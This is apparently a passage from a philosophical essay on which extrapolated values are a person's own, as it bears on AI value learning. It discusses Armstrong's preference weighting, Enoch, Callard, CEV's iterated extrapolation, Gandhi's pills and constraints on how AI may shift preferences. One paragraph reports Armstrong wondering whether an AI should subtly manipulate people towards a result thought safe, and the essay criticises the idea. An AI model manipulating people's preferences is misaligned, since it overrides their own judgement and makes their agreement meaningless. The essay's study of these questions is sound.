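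| Highest order counted | Strength of her wish to be less driven | Weight of answering | Weight of leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | not counted | 60 | 40 | answer |
| Second | 0.5 | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 40 | leave |
| Third | 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2 | 60 × 0.8 = 48 | 40 | answer |
| Fourth | 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35 | 60 × 0.65 = 39 | 40 | leave |

In the last row, Maya's fourth-order preference halves her third-order one from 0.6 to 0.3. Each order changes the answer, so it matters where the AI stops. Maya has a limited number of preferences, and Armstrong's method stops when it has used them all, which is less arbitrary than refusing to go on.

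However, people have few preferences in mind at any moment, so Armstrong also counts those they would form in reply to short hypothetical questions. If the AI asked Maya what she thought of her latest suspicion, she might form a fifth-order preference, and the answer could change again. Armstrong warns that questions can create new preferences. He limits them to questions that wouldn't put the person in an unusual state of mind, but this doesn't determine how many orders to ask about.

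Anyone who weights meta-preferences also concedes Watson's third step, because they treat a meta-preference as one more competing desire, with a strength like any other. Armstrong can accept this, because he wants an adequate summary of everything a person prefers and doesn't claim that higher orders have special authority. But the summary may be wrong about which desires are the person's own. Suppose an unwilling addict's craving has a weight of 90, his desire to refrain has a weight of 30, and his meta-preference against the craving has a strength of 0.5. The meta-preference halves the craving to 45, which still outweighs the desire to refrain. It would need a strength of more than 2/3 to change the result, and more than 0.8 if the craving grew to 150. So as his addiction worsens, the AI becomes more likely to conclude that he wants the drug, though he opposes the craving as firmly as ever.

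A self-governing policy of Bratman's kind would give the craving zero weight, however strong it was. Armstrong's agenda can come close to this, because it allows meta-preferences about the synthesis itself, and the addict may want the AI to ignore his cravings. But the AI combines these meta-preferences by the standard method, even when they contradict that method, so the wish to ignore cravings is also weighed against his other preferences. The designers' method therefore ultimately determines the result. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with features of people's mental models is an assumption we choose to make, and that the procedure constructs the resulting utility function. A commenter on his earlier post *A theory of human values* thinks that any such proposal must at some point hand control to a framework or reflection procedure that people have specified in advance.

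Armstrong leaves one kind of preference unresolved because it refers to itself. A person may object to any values that a procedure announces as hers, just because a procedure announced them. He thinks almost everyone has a weak preference of this kind, and that people will tend to answer "no" when an AI tells them what they really prefer. Suppose the AI tells Maya that on balance, by 40 to 39, she prefers to leave her messages until morning, and she disagrees. Her refusal may be outweighed if the AI treats it as one more preference, but if it settles the matter, her present endorsement has an authority that none of the weights gave it. Armstrong suggests involving people in the construction so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also wonders whether the AI should subtly manipulate people towards the result if it were known to be safe. But if Maya agreed because she had been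 manipulated, her agreement would not be evidence that the preference had been hers.

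## Whether the present self can judge values it does not yet understand

If Maya's refusal settles what she prefers, her present self judges every value an AI attributes to her. Someone who worries about alienation may like this result, since it makes a value a person's own only when her present commitments support it. Maya at least knows what it is like to answer messages in the evening and to leave them. But an extrapolation might also credit her with a passion or a scruple that she cannot yet assess, and then her yes or no would be a guess.

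### Why a person should listen to a better-informed self

Philosophers ran into this problem while explaining what is good for a person. A man's wants can rest on mistakes, as when he wants to drink from a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. Knowing all the facts would correct such wants, but it would also remove some that are good for him to have. He wouldn't want to look up the times of tonight's films, because he would already know them, but the actual man needs to look them up if he hopes to see one. Peter Railton and others therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Connie Rosati (1995) named these "Ideal Advisor" theories and argued that such an adviser may have no authority over the person it advises.

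The adviser has to know what it would be like to live each of the lives open to the person, and can't learn this from facts alone. A shy archivist can't appreciate what a politician enjoys about a crowd unless she takes on a politician's temperament, which she would then have to give up to appreciate the next life. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, discusses a chameleon-like adviser who changes in this way, and doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible. Even if some version of the archivist could appreciate every life equally well, the actual archivist might still ask why that version's ranking should have authority for her.

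Rosati also argues, as Beaulieu (1997) reports, that these theories can't help a person ask what kind of person to be, because they identify her with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This lets the adviser take account of the archivist's ideal of boldness, but it doesn't explain why that ideal should prevail over her shyness. If the ideal is only one motive among many, it needs a weight, as Maya's wishes did.

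### Rosati's two tiers

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati made a proposal of her own. Internalism in this sense is the view that nothing can be good for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. The simplest version requires only that she would care about it under some improved conditions. That is too easy to satisfy, because a theorist could count three years in a cult as an improvement. Rosati therefore sets two requirements, which make up what she calls two-tier internalism:

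- Under the improved conditions, and thinking about her actual situation as one she is about to be in, the person would care about the thing for her actual self.
- Under "ordinary optimal conditions", the person would care about what she would want for herself under the improved ones.

Ordinary optimal conditions are the best conditions people can normally reach for thinking about such questions. The person is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking information she could easily get. Someone could still ask why her calm judgment should represent her when she is agitated, but most people already put off large decisions until they have slept.

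Rosati proposes this as a requirement on what can be good for someone, and one can object that some things benefit people who would never care about them. The objection is weaker if the requirement is on which values are a person's own, because a value she wouldn't care about under any conditions she respects is unlikely to be hers.

Her second requirement can distinguish between a Fred with less hatred and a Fred with fewer scruples. Predicted regret could not, since each would repudiate the other. On a calm morning, the actual Fred would probably care what he would want if he hated less, because he hopes to lose his hatred. He has no comparable reason to care what he would want if his scruples wore off. This verdict doesn't depend on hatred being bad, and a Fred who was proud of his hatred and ashamed of his scruples would get the opposite one.

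The requirement is much harder to apply to a large extrapolation. Arbital's conditions include knowing everything the AI knows and being able to consider all the arguments as fast as it does. Fred can form a view about what he would want after a talk with the elders. But however calm he is, he has little idea what it would mean to know what the AI knows, so he can say that he trusts the process but can't give an opinion about where it leads.

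### Enoch's patients

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks when hypothetical consent can replace actual consent, even though it can look as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. Enoch's test is to ask why actual consent mattered. If hypothetical consent serves the same purpose, it may sometimes be an adequate substitute.

Enoch compares five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One refuses because she is a Christian Scientist and, in the example, her faith forbids transfusions. Another refuses because he is anxious about needles. Two more have the same attitudes but arrive unconscious, and the fifth is unconscious and would gladly have agreed. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the others, but is confident that treating a Christian Scientist,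 conscious or not, is more troubling than treating the corresponding patient who fears needles.

Both unconscious patients would have refused, so what they would have said doesn't explain the difference. Enoch stipulates that both would drop their objections if they were rational, so what they would have said then doesn't explain it either. The difference also remains if the Christian Scientist would be happy afterwards to have had the transfusion. This last point matters for Fred, because part of the case against killing Steve was that a later Fred would be horrified by it. If Enoch is right, a later self's horror or gratitude isn't what makes a commitment central to the person who has it now.

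Enoch explains the difference by depth. The anxious patient may want to be rid of his fear and not want it to decide what he does. The Christian Scientist endorses her refusal, and it fits her other desires and her idea of who she is, so overriding it is "an assault on her very self". Enoch takes this from Frankfurt but thinks it holds even if Frankfurt never solved the regress problem, because harmony between higher and lower desires can show how deep a commitment is without being the final source of its authority. The doctor doesn't have to believe any Christian Science doctrine, because a different deep commitment that led the patient to refuse would give him the same reason to hold back.

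A person's deep commitments can conflict with his hypothetical consent. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist, devout but weak-willed, who would have asked for a transfusion if he had been awake and facing death. Enoch sees no clear answer and suspects that both the commitment and the predicted request matter. In a footnote he mentions a believer who would have lost his faith if he had been conscious, and is unsure what to say about that case. Extrapolation constantly produces cases like this one, since it depends on what people would think after experiences they haven't had.

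### Non-alienation and sovereignty

Enoch then separates two concerns that are both called autonomy. Non-alienation means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the last say. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt even after he has explained that the decision is his. She violates his sovereignty without threatening his deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes answer a concern about alienation, but it can't answer a claim of sovereignty, because he has actually decided, and what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

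Enoch allows a little idealisation even about sovereignty. Someone who corrects an apparent slip in a composer's score may be respecting her sovereignty over the piece. If she insists it isn't a slip, someone who corrects it anyway might be loyal to her deep commitments but can't claim to respect her sovereignty. Similarly, a government that follows everyone's deep commitments but gives them no say is still a dictatorship.

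The ownership that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman try to explain is a matter of non-alienation. Fred's hatred is like the fear of needles, because he hopes to be rid of it. If his principle about hatred is more than a phrase he learned as a child, it is like the Christian Scientist's faith. An AI that discounts his hatred therefore doesn't alienate him from himself. It overrules his decision to kill Steve, but this doesn't violate his sovereignty, because Fred has no right to decide whether Steve lives. But if Fred learns that the diamond is in box B and still insists on box A, the choice is his, even if every better-informed version of him would choose B.

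Enoch's hypothetical conditions bring out the attitudes a person identifies with and filter out some he is alienated from. They aren't meant to supply new ones. Fred's deep commitments may rule out a solar system made of paperclips, but they can't show what he would love after an education he hasn't had.

### A veto or a blank cheque

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be tied to what moves her and that what would move her if she were fully informed is an improvement on what moves her now. These are easy to reconcile when the information is about things like bleach or boxes. But when learning changes the person's character, the improved motives may no longer be tied to the ones she has.

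Suppose Fred's people feel no obligation to strangers, but Fred would come to feel one after years of living among other peoples. If the present Fred can approve only values he understands, and understanding a value includes seeing why anyone would care about it, he will not approve this one. Someone could explain it to him in an afternoon, and he could repeat the explanation correctly and still think it an odd custom, so the extrapolated wish is not at short distance. Requiring this kind of understanding blocks most moral growth, because someone who already saw the point of a value would hardly need to grow into it.

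Fred could instead approve only the method. Like a policy of accepting whatever long reflection produces, this would cover both the obligation to strangers and an enormous value on cheesecake, so he would be approving values without knowing what they are. Rosati's second requirement faces the same objection, since a person can sincerely care what a wiser self would want without having any idea what that is. Fred could keep the right to reject a result on seeing it, but if he rejected every result that struck him as odd, he would again be approving only what he understands.

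Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, holds that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless she lets them. She must then decide how much to let them, and she can decide well or badly. A medical student sensibly trusts a training that will change her in ways she can't foresee. She has met doctors and mostly likes how the training changed them, she knows roughly which of her attitudes it will affect, and she can leave. These facts limit how far she has to trust it. An extrapolation of all her values over several centuries would have no such limits unless someone built them in.

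### Learning to love music

The dilemma assumes that a person either understands a value or doesn't. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who are partway to understanding one. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music and doesn't yet. The student has to keep herself awake through the pieces and might promise herself a treat for lasting to the end. A classmate who only wants an easy grade may do the same, but the student would drop the treats if they stopped helping her to listen.

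Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*. They are versions of the reasons she hopes to have later, and she knows they are defective. Callard argued in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that more familiar kinds of reason can't take their place. An easy grade would satisfy the classmate even if he never enjoyed the music, and the student can't yet act from a love of music she doesn't have.

According to a review in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Callard also rejects the idea that a person makes one decision to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself. Thomason, in a review of *Aspiration*, describes how people become parents. On and off, they imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children, and the decision to go ahead is only one point in a longer process. Approving a method and then receiving its results is much closer to the single decision that Callard rejects.

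The student probably doesn't own the love of music yet. On the strict version of Frankfurt's test she can't, because she doesn't yet have the desire that a volition would support. She comes closer on Watson's account, since she judges that music is worth loving, although she takes this partly on trust. If she has a policy of making time to listen, Bratman can say that the project of coming to love music is hers. She still doesn't love music, but she has a good claim that the love would be her own if she reached it through this project.

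Callard considers a related puzzle about how people can create their own values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't created anything, and if they don't, it is hard to see how the change was her doing. Callard answers that the later self makes sense of the earlier one. The student's efforts are intelligible only as attempts to reach the love she is aiming at, so they belong to the same activity as that love, even though she can't fully say what she is doing or why. This works best for a student who succeeds. Another student might set out to love Bach and end up caring mostly about the prices of rare recordings, and it isn't obvious that this interest explains his efforts better than the love he failed to reach. An AI choosing among possible later selves would need to know which of them the student was aiming at, and she is assumed not to fully understand that herself.

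In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, Wolfson agrees that she has found a real phenomenon but objects that her aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits, with no actual desire to engage in them. Most people who learn to love music probably enjoy some of it from the start, or are at least curious. If so, part of the later love is already present, and the AI has more evidence than the student's belief that music must be worth the trouble.

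Fred may be an aspirant too. If he still hopes to be free of hatred after he gives up the myth of the celestial beings, the myth will have been a defective version of a reason that he comes to grasp better. But the student acknowledges that her understanding is defective and works to improve it. If Fred merely enjoys the myth and takes no steps to hate people less, he admires a value without aspiring to it.

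### When a model does the learning

Suppose an AI models the student's next ten years, and in the model she comes to love Wagner, while the real student is still bored in class. On Callard's view, the AI's involvement isn't a problem in itself, because aspirants need teachers, coaches and other helpers, and know that they do. But a teacher helps a student who goes on listening, and who can tell the teacher that Wagner doesn't move her or drop the class. The modelled student can do these things too, and a good model would show her dropping out if she would. The real student has done none of them, and the AI has given her only a forecast.

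A person who wants to appreciate music can use an AI's forecast that she will come to love Wagner in her own project. She might try Wagner next week, or keep listening through a dull month because she has reason to think the dullness will pass. It would be different if the AI treated the love of Wagner as a value she already had and filled her evenings with opera, leaving her less time for her friends. If the AI predicted that Wagner would come to matter more to her than her friends, her wish to appreciate music would not support that ranking.

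Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, asked whether the objections to ideal advisers also apply to extrapolating one person's volition, which they call Personal CEV. They took four objections from David Sobel:

- A person's informed self would have different opinions at different times. Giving one moment the last word looks arbitrary, and combining the opinions requires some way of trading them off.
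- Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can bias a person about another. The adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. A remembered life may then seem so unlike the life as she lived it that she can't judge it properly.
- The process of forgetting and remembering might drive the adviser mad.
- The adviser might recommend death, as in the alienation worry, because it sees the actual person's life much as people might see their own after a severe brain injury.

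Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that CEV is meant to help an AI find out what is good for a person, accurately enough to decide what kind of superintelligence to create. It doesn't define that good, so errors that would refute a definition need not refute it. They also sketch a parliament, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, and some of them vote on choices and trade with one another. The AI can then combine their opinions without any version having to live several lives and forget them. They concede that the objection about being better off dead probably still applies. They add that no member could compare all the possible lives, that choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad", and that the simulated members might have moral claims.

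Their distinction between defining a value and finding out about it helps less with ownership. An AI can find out that the student would love Wagner, but if the love becomes hers only when she comes to it, the AI can't find out that it is already hers, however many versions of her it consults. Muehlhauser and Williamson write that they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. So two people who helped design the method would accept its authority, as Rosati's second requirement demands, but each person has to be asked separately. A commenter wondered why a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when people don't accept one as the final answer to disagreements between them. The method also weights each view by how many simulated paths lead to it. If 70 of 100 simulated Freds came to despise strangers because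 their paths ran through a war, they could outvote the rest, whatever the present Fred thinks of letting a war shape his values.

In a comment on the same post, Yudkowsky gave the present self a larger role. He suspected that the verdict of "better off dead" comes from the human habit of judging gains and losses relative to one's current position, with a loss hurting about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. That habit produces circular preferences, so the extrapolation would have to remove it anyway, and the adviser would then no longer see the actual person's life as a terrible fall from its own. He also questioned whether living a life puts someone in the best position to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he didn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He preferred to model how his *current* values judge his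 future experiences, including his current values about satisfying desires he doesn't have yet.

On this approach, the AI can treat heroin and Wagner differently. The student wants to come to love music and to be able to satisfy that love when she has it, whereas hardly anyone wants to acquire a craving for heroin in order to satisfy it. But the approach only works if the person already has some relevant attitude. If Fred felt nothing that bore on strangers, his current values couldn't favour becoming a man who helps them. If he admires an uncle who once fed a group of strangers through a hard winter, even if he can't say why, that admiration is a start, and an AI could look for attitudes like it before crediting him with any larger value.

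## Endorsement by a series of improved selves

Fred's admiration for his uncle doesn't tell an AI how much he should come to care about strangers. The AI could find out by improving Fred slightly, asking the improved Fred what further improvement he would want, and repeating the process. Each Fred would have to judge only a Fred much like himself, so none of them would need to approve values far beyond his understanding. CEV uses a procedure of this kind to settle what counts as an improvement. But the successive Freds may disagree, and then whether the resulting values are Fred's own depends on which of them has to approve.

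### The order of evaluation

Yudkowsky describes the procedure in reply to a reader who thought that a rare person's vision might be what most people would want once they were wise enough. He answers that an AI can't ask what definition of wisdom someone would choose if they were wiser. The question is circular, because the AI needs the definition to work out who the wiser person is. In the same way, he says, nobody can ask what definition of the nonsense word "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier.

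The AI can instead take the questions in order. It first works out what definition of wisdom a person would choose if he knew more and thought faster, which requires no prior definition of wisdom. It then works out what definition he would choose if he were wise by that first definition, wisdom-1. This gives wisdom-2, and so on, with the AI keeping track of the growing distance from the present self. If the definitions stop changing, the procedure has reached a steady state. In Yudkowsky's image, the extrapolation has to climb the mountain of a person's volition from the foothills of his current self. The volition can't reach down "like a skyhook" and lift the extrapolation up.

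Suppose Fred, once he knows more, says that a wise man is never angry. A Fred who fits this description is so calm that he is slow to defend a neighbour, and he decides that a wise man is angry about the right things. If a Fred who fits the new description agrees with it, the definition is stable. Each endorsement in this procedure comes from a different self, whereas the regress of higher-order desires adds attitudes within one self.

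The same ordering helps with CEV's filter. The AI can tell Fred about his hatred before asking whether he wants his desire to kill Steve to count.

Programmers have to choose an initial definition of volition, and Yudkowsky writes that different satisfactory definitions may lead to different end points, each consistent by its own standard, or may all converge. An AI could survey the end points to see if one stands out. If several are equally good, he is content with any of them, as long as people end up with a pleasant world. He accepts that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might determine the result. This is a reasonable attitude to choosing rules for humankind, but it doesn't help determine which values are a person's own. If Fred could have ended up with either of two incompatible sets of values, both being pleasant doesn't make either of them his.

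### Candour and loyalty

A small model shows how this can happen to one person. Let *x*, a number from 0 to 1, be the weight that Nadia gives to candour over loyalty when they conflict. At 0 she would never tell a truth that harmed a friend, and at 1 she would never hold one back. Suppose the weight she *wishes* she gave is

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

If her weight is below 0.5, she wishes she were somewhat more loyal, and if it is above 0.5, somewhat more candid. This is plausible enough, since people who value loyalty tend to admire those who are more loyal than they are. The AI moves her to the weight she wishes for, asks again, and repeats.

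| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.336 | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.077 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Starting at 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.664 | 0.737 | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.983 | 0.999 |

No Nadia in either series wants to change her weight by as much as 0.1, but the two series end at opposite extremes. Both ends are steady because f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so a Nadia at either end has no tendency to change and is satisfied in Frankfurt's later sense. Her approval is no evidence that the value belongs to the original Nadia, because the procedure would have produced an equally contented Nadia at the other end. An AI that misread her starting weight by 0.06 could send her to the wrong end.

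A woman at 0.45 does lean towards loyalty, so the two ends may reflect a real difference, but she leans only slightly, and she wished to be at 0.425. By repeating the step, the AI treats a wish for a particular amount of change as a wish to go as far as possible in that direction. If it stops after one step, it gives her what she wished for, but the new Nadia then wishes to be at 0.389. CEV's phrase "the people we wished we were" leaves open whether the AI should grant the wish once or go on granting the wishes of whoever results.

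Tracking distance doesn't prevent this either, because Nadia would understand complete loyalty without an explanation. She has friends who would lie to the police for each other, and she doesn't want to be like them.

### Gandhi's pills

A story by the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) counts against the view that extrapolated values are a person's own if every self in the series approves, not just the last one. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The next offer is $1 million for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because a Gandhi with 99% of his pacifism is still most unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives.

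Suppose Gandhi, on reflection, would take five of these pills and then stop. The Gandhi who decides about the sixth has 95% of the original reluctance to kill, cares a little less about pacifism, and sees no great harm in going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, but no more, he will end up taking 100 pills and losing all his reluctance. Each Gandhi approved of the next five pills, though the original would have abhorred the result.

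Alexander's remedy is a fence, meaning a limit that Gandhi commits himself to in advance. He can swear to take only five pills, or leave the things he treasures most with a friend who has instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is not the uniquely right number, but a limit set in advance can hold when a fresh judgement at each pill would not. The 95% Gandhi would like to set a limit of his own at 90%, so the fence works only if the earlier Gandhi's commitment binds him.

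The money gives Gandhi a good reason to *take the pill*, but no reason to think killing is less bad, and he doesn't think so when he swallows it. If approving a step means thinking that the new attitude is better than the old one, Gandhi never approved any of the steps. This stricter requirement rules out the pills but not Nadia's moves, because each Nadia thinks the next one has a better balance of candour and loyalty.

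Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, applied this kind of drift to CEV. A commenter on the post imagines showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what CEV should not do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. The human isn't smart enough to answer, and asks to be made a little smarter. The AI is willing, but asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe. Another commenter guesses that the very first step would be forbidden, since getting a few steps right without knowing what one was doing would be a coincidence. In Alexander's story, this would mean refusing a million dollars to become someone almost indistinguishable from oneself, which seems excessive.

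### Judging a life from its last state

Some researchers on AI alignment have proposed letting the later self judge. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to govern how AI systems change people's preferences, because they think long enough interaction inevitably changes them. They are concerned with real people using real products, but they also have to decide which moment in a changing series of preferences counts. Following earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, they point out that existing training methods already settle this implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences people had early on, while training on human feedback favours those they have after the interaction.

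In their model, a person has a preference state θ at each moment, with layers for immediate wants, practical goals, commitments about identity, and abstract values. They cite Frankfurt's 1971 essay for the identity layer. A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of what happens up to a final time *T*, including the AI's actions and the person's beliefs and preferences. One of their requirements is "reflective endorsement", which they measure by

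J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T).

Here D_refl is how dissatisfied the person would be with the trajectory if she judged it by her final preference state, θ_T. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. The AI may follow a policy only if this dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance. Kanwal and Tran call the requirement "horizon-relative" because whether a policy meets it depends on which moment counts as the end. They mention alternatives such as requiring endorsement over a period, and say they chose a fixed end for simplicity.

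They leave the exact form of D_refl open. A crude stand-in is the gap between the weight Nadia has and the weight she wishes she had. Starting from a weight of 0.45, the gap is 0.025 at first, rises to 0.093 at step 5, and falls below 0.001 by step 8. With a tolerance of 0.05, the trajectory fails if it is evaluated halfway and passes if it is evaluated at the end, so the drift counts as a fault only while it is under way.

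Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this requirement alone. They add four others, and whether these solve the problem depends on the details.

**Inner coherence** limits the total conflict between a person's layers of preference over time. Nadia's wish to be more loyal than she is could count as such a conflict. If we measure it by the same gap and don't discount later conflict, keeping her at 0.45 adds 0.025 per period, which comes to more than 0.45 after 19 periods. Letting her drift to 0 adds 0.45 in total, so in the long run the constraint favours the drift. Nudging her to 0.5 would produce even less conflict, because she would then have no wish to change, although she had wished to go the other way.

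**Bounded influence** limits how far the AI may shift her preferences from where they would be under some baseline, both at any one moment and in total. For the limit at each moment, Kanwal and Tran's formula compares her state under the AI's policy with her state under the baseline at the same time. Small steps therefore count together toward the limit, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. If the baseline Nadia stays at 0.45 and the limit is 0.1, the AI can take her to 0.389 but not to 0.336. In the same way, a limit of 5% would stop Gandhi at the sixth pill, because the later Gandhi can't change the baseline.

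This is the most useful of the constraints against drift, but it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is how Nadia would develop without the AI, and she would have drifted to complete loyalty anyway, the constraint has no divergence to limit. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be with a human tutor, since a student who learns nothing is a poor standard. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. An extrapolation has no natural baseline, because nothing has happened to the person yet. Using the unchanged present self as the baseline would effectively give her the final say on how far the series may go.

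**Epistemic integrity** requires that the AI not increase the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. This requirement would help Fred, whose plan to kill Steve depends on a mistake about himself. It doesn't affect Gandhi, who knows what the pills do, or Nadia, who has no false beliefs in the model.

**Empowerment** is the only one Kanwal and Tran don't express as a formula. When an AI is unsure what a person wants, it should keep her options open, including her ability to come to want other things. So an AI that couldn't tell whether Nadia was at 0.49 or 0.51 should not commit her to either extreme. Once she has reached an extreme, though, she is quite certain of what she wants, and this reason for keeping her options open no longer applies.

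Kanwal and Tran don't claim that these five requirements are uniquely correct. They accept that somebody has to decide which changes of preference in a model count as improvements. They call the requirements meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, who used it for a person's own preferences about her preferences. In Kanwal and Tran's model, meta-preferences are constraints that a designer writes into the system, and Nadia might not share them.

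### Where a procedure gets its authority

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some idealising procedure. If her values were stored in one place, like the goal of an imaginary robot programmed to maximise paperclips, an AI could improve everything else about her without changing them. But human values are mixed up with beliefs and habits of thought, and on this view they are whatever the procedure yields. Somebody therefore has to choose the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so.

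One way to choose an extrapolation procedure is to do so without consulting the person's attitudes. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate but doubts that it is enough. He imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines and says that choosing happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone wrong. The order in which a person learns things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods, that turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows that it would convert him can regard it as brainwashing, though after reading it he would think it had given him an insight.

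Another way is to use the procedure the person actually favours. This fits CEV's appeal to the people we wish we were. But people may be torn about procedures too, and if their present view settles the matter, they can't be wrong about which procedure to use. Carlsmith thinks this misdescribes how people reflect. Someone who learns that her favourite method of reflection would lead her to give up something she cherishes may conclude that the method is flawed.

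The remaining option is the procedure she would favour if she were idealised. This is circular unless the AI takes the steps in order, and even then the self that a procedure produces can easily approve of it. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". If he could brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he could probably do it so that the victim would call it seeing the light. Nadia's two ends are also examples of this easy self-approval.

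He also considers having other selves check every step. Ten copies of him might think about a question for a thousand years, taking only steps that another ten copies would endorse after a thousand years of thought. But he sees no reason to stop at ten copies, or a thousand years, or one layer of checking. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the output of an ideal process *constitutes* her values, because he can always think of a better process. He grants that it isn't an objection to a process that someone merely prefers to her current judgement.

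The procedures might still converge on the same answer. Suppose that instead of f, Nadia's wishes followed g(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x. She would then go from 0.45 to 0.48, 0.492 and on towards 0.5, and someone starting at 0.95 would go to 0.68, 0.572 and on towards the same value. A small error at the start would then not change the result. But if every starting point leads to 0.5, the result doesn't depend on where Nadia began, and the procedure alone may determine it. Carlsmith raises a darker version of this possibility, in which some idea takes over every one of his selves on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Convergence is better evidence that the resulting values are Nadia's own when she already recognises the reasons that change her wishes.

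### Which self has to approve

The first self, each self along the way, and the last self are the candidates for whose approval counts. The cases of Nadia, Gandhi and Fred show how one of these selves can approve when another does not.

| Change | First self, shown the end | Each self, shown the next step | Last self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia moves from 0.45 to 0 | rejects it | approves | approves |
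| Gandhi becomes a murderer | rejects it | takes the pills | probably has no regrets |
| Fred comes to feel an obligation to strangers | finds it odd | could approve | approves |

Approval by the last self, or by each self in turn, doesn't distinguish Fred's moral growth from the loss of Gandhi's pacifism, and the first self would refuse both. Requiring every self's approval is even stricter. Kanwal and Tran report a rule from Carroll and colleagues that allows an AI to do only what is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every preference state in the model. If the Nadia at 0 and the Nadia at 1 both have a say, the rule allows neither direction, and the AI does nothing.

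The case against giving the first self a veto is historical. Yudkowsky asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought if they could have seen the country in 2000. The abolitionists would have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He expects that something about a good future would horrify people today too. He considers appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he calls this difficult to set up safely and leaves open whether it is necessary.

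The first self could judge the reasons for each change instead of the end result. Nadia at 0.45 may have noticed that her bluntness hurts people, and thinks she should move to 0.425 because of it. If Nadia at 0.425 has learned nothing new and wants to move further for the same reason, she is counting it twice. This always happens in the model, because f depends only on her current position and not on anything she learns. Fred, by contrast, comes to feel an obligation after years of living among strangers and seeing what they need. The present Fred can't yet feel that obligation, but he can recognise that the later Fred has learned something.

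This test would stop Nadia's drift after one step and allow Fred's growth. It wouldn't exclude the influence of the novel that turns people into egoists, because reading it is also a new experience. To exclude that influence, the altruist needs a view about which experiences he is willing to learn from, and Bratman's policies about how to change one's mind are the most promising source of one.

An AI could also stop before the next step and tell the real Nadia that she would probably come to want 0.389. If she then spends a year being more tactful and still wants to be more loyal, the next step starts from someone who has lived with the last one and can say what it was like. Reporting back would not remove Gandhi's need for a fence, because a real Gandhi also chooses the sixth pill.

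## People divided about who they want to be

At every step of the model, Nadia wished for one particular balance of candour and loyalty, but some people have two wishes about themselves that can't both come true. Miriam teaches physics and belongs to a strict congregation. She wants to be a devout woman who prays every morning and lets religious law decide what she may do. She also wants to be someone who accepts nothing on authority and drops a belief as soon as the evidence turns against it. She is partly ashamed and partly proud when she misses prayers to finish an experiment, and also when she leaves the experiment to pray, though for the opposite reasons. CEV directs an AI towards the people we wish we were, and Miriam's two wishes about who to be are incompatible.

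### Conflict with a desire and conflict between ideals

Frankfurt's unwilling addict suffers at least as much as Miriam, but he is on one side of his conflict. He wants the desire to refrain to move him, and only the craving opposes it. An AI that asked him who he wants to be would get one answer. Fred is in the same position once he knows about his hatred, as long as he keeps his principle. But Miriam has one volition to act from devotion and another to act from independent judgement, and she regards neither as a mere urge. The philosopher Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's early cases depend on how first-order desires relate to higher-order volitions, and that in his later articles Frankfurt raises a similar question about how the higher-order attitudes relate to one another.

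Frankfurt calls people ambivalent when their higher-order attitudes conflict, and wholehearted when they are undivided at that level. The addict can therefore be wholehearted even though he always fails to resist his craving. In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt wrote that a wholehearted person may still face opposition within himself, as long as he is resolutely on one side of the struggle.

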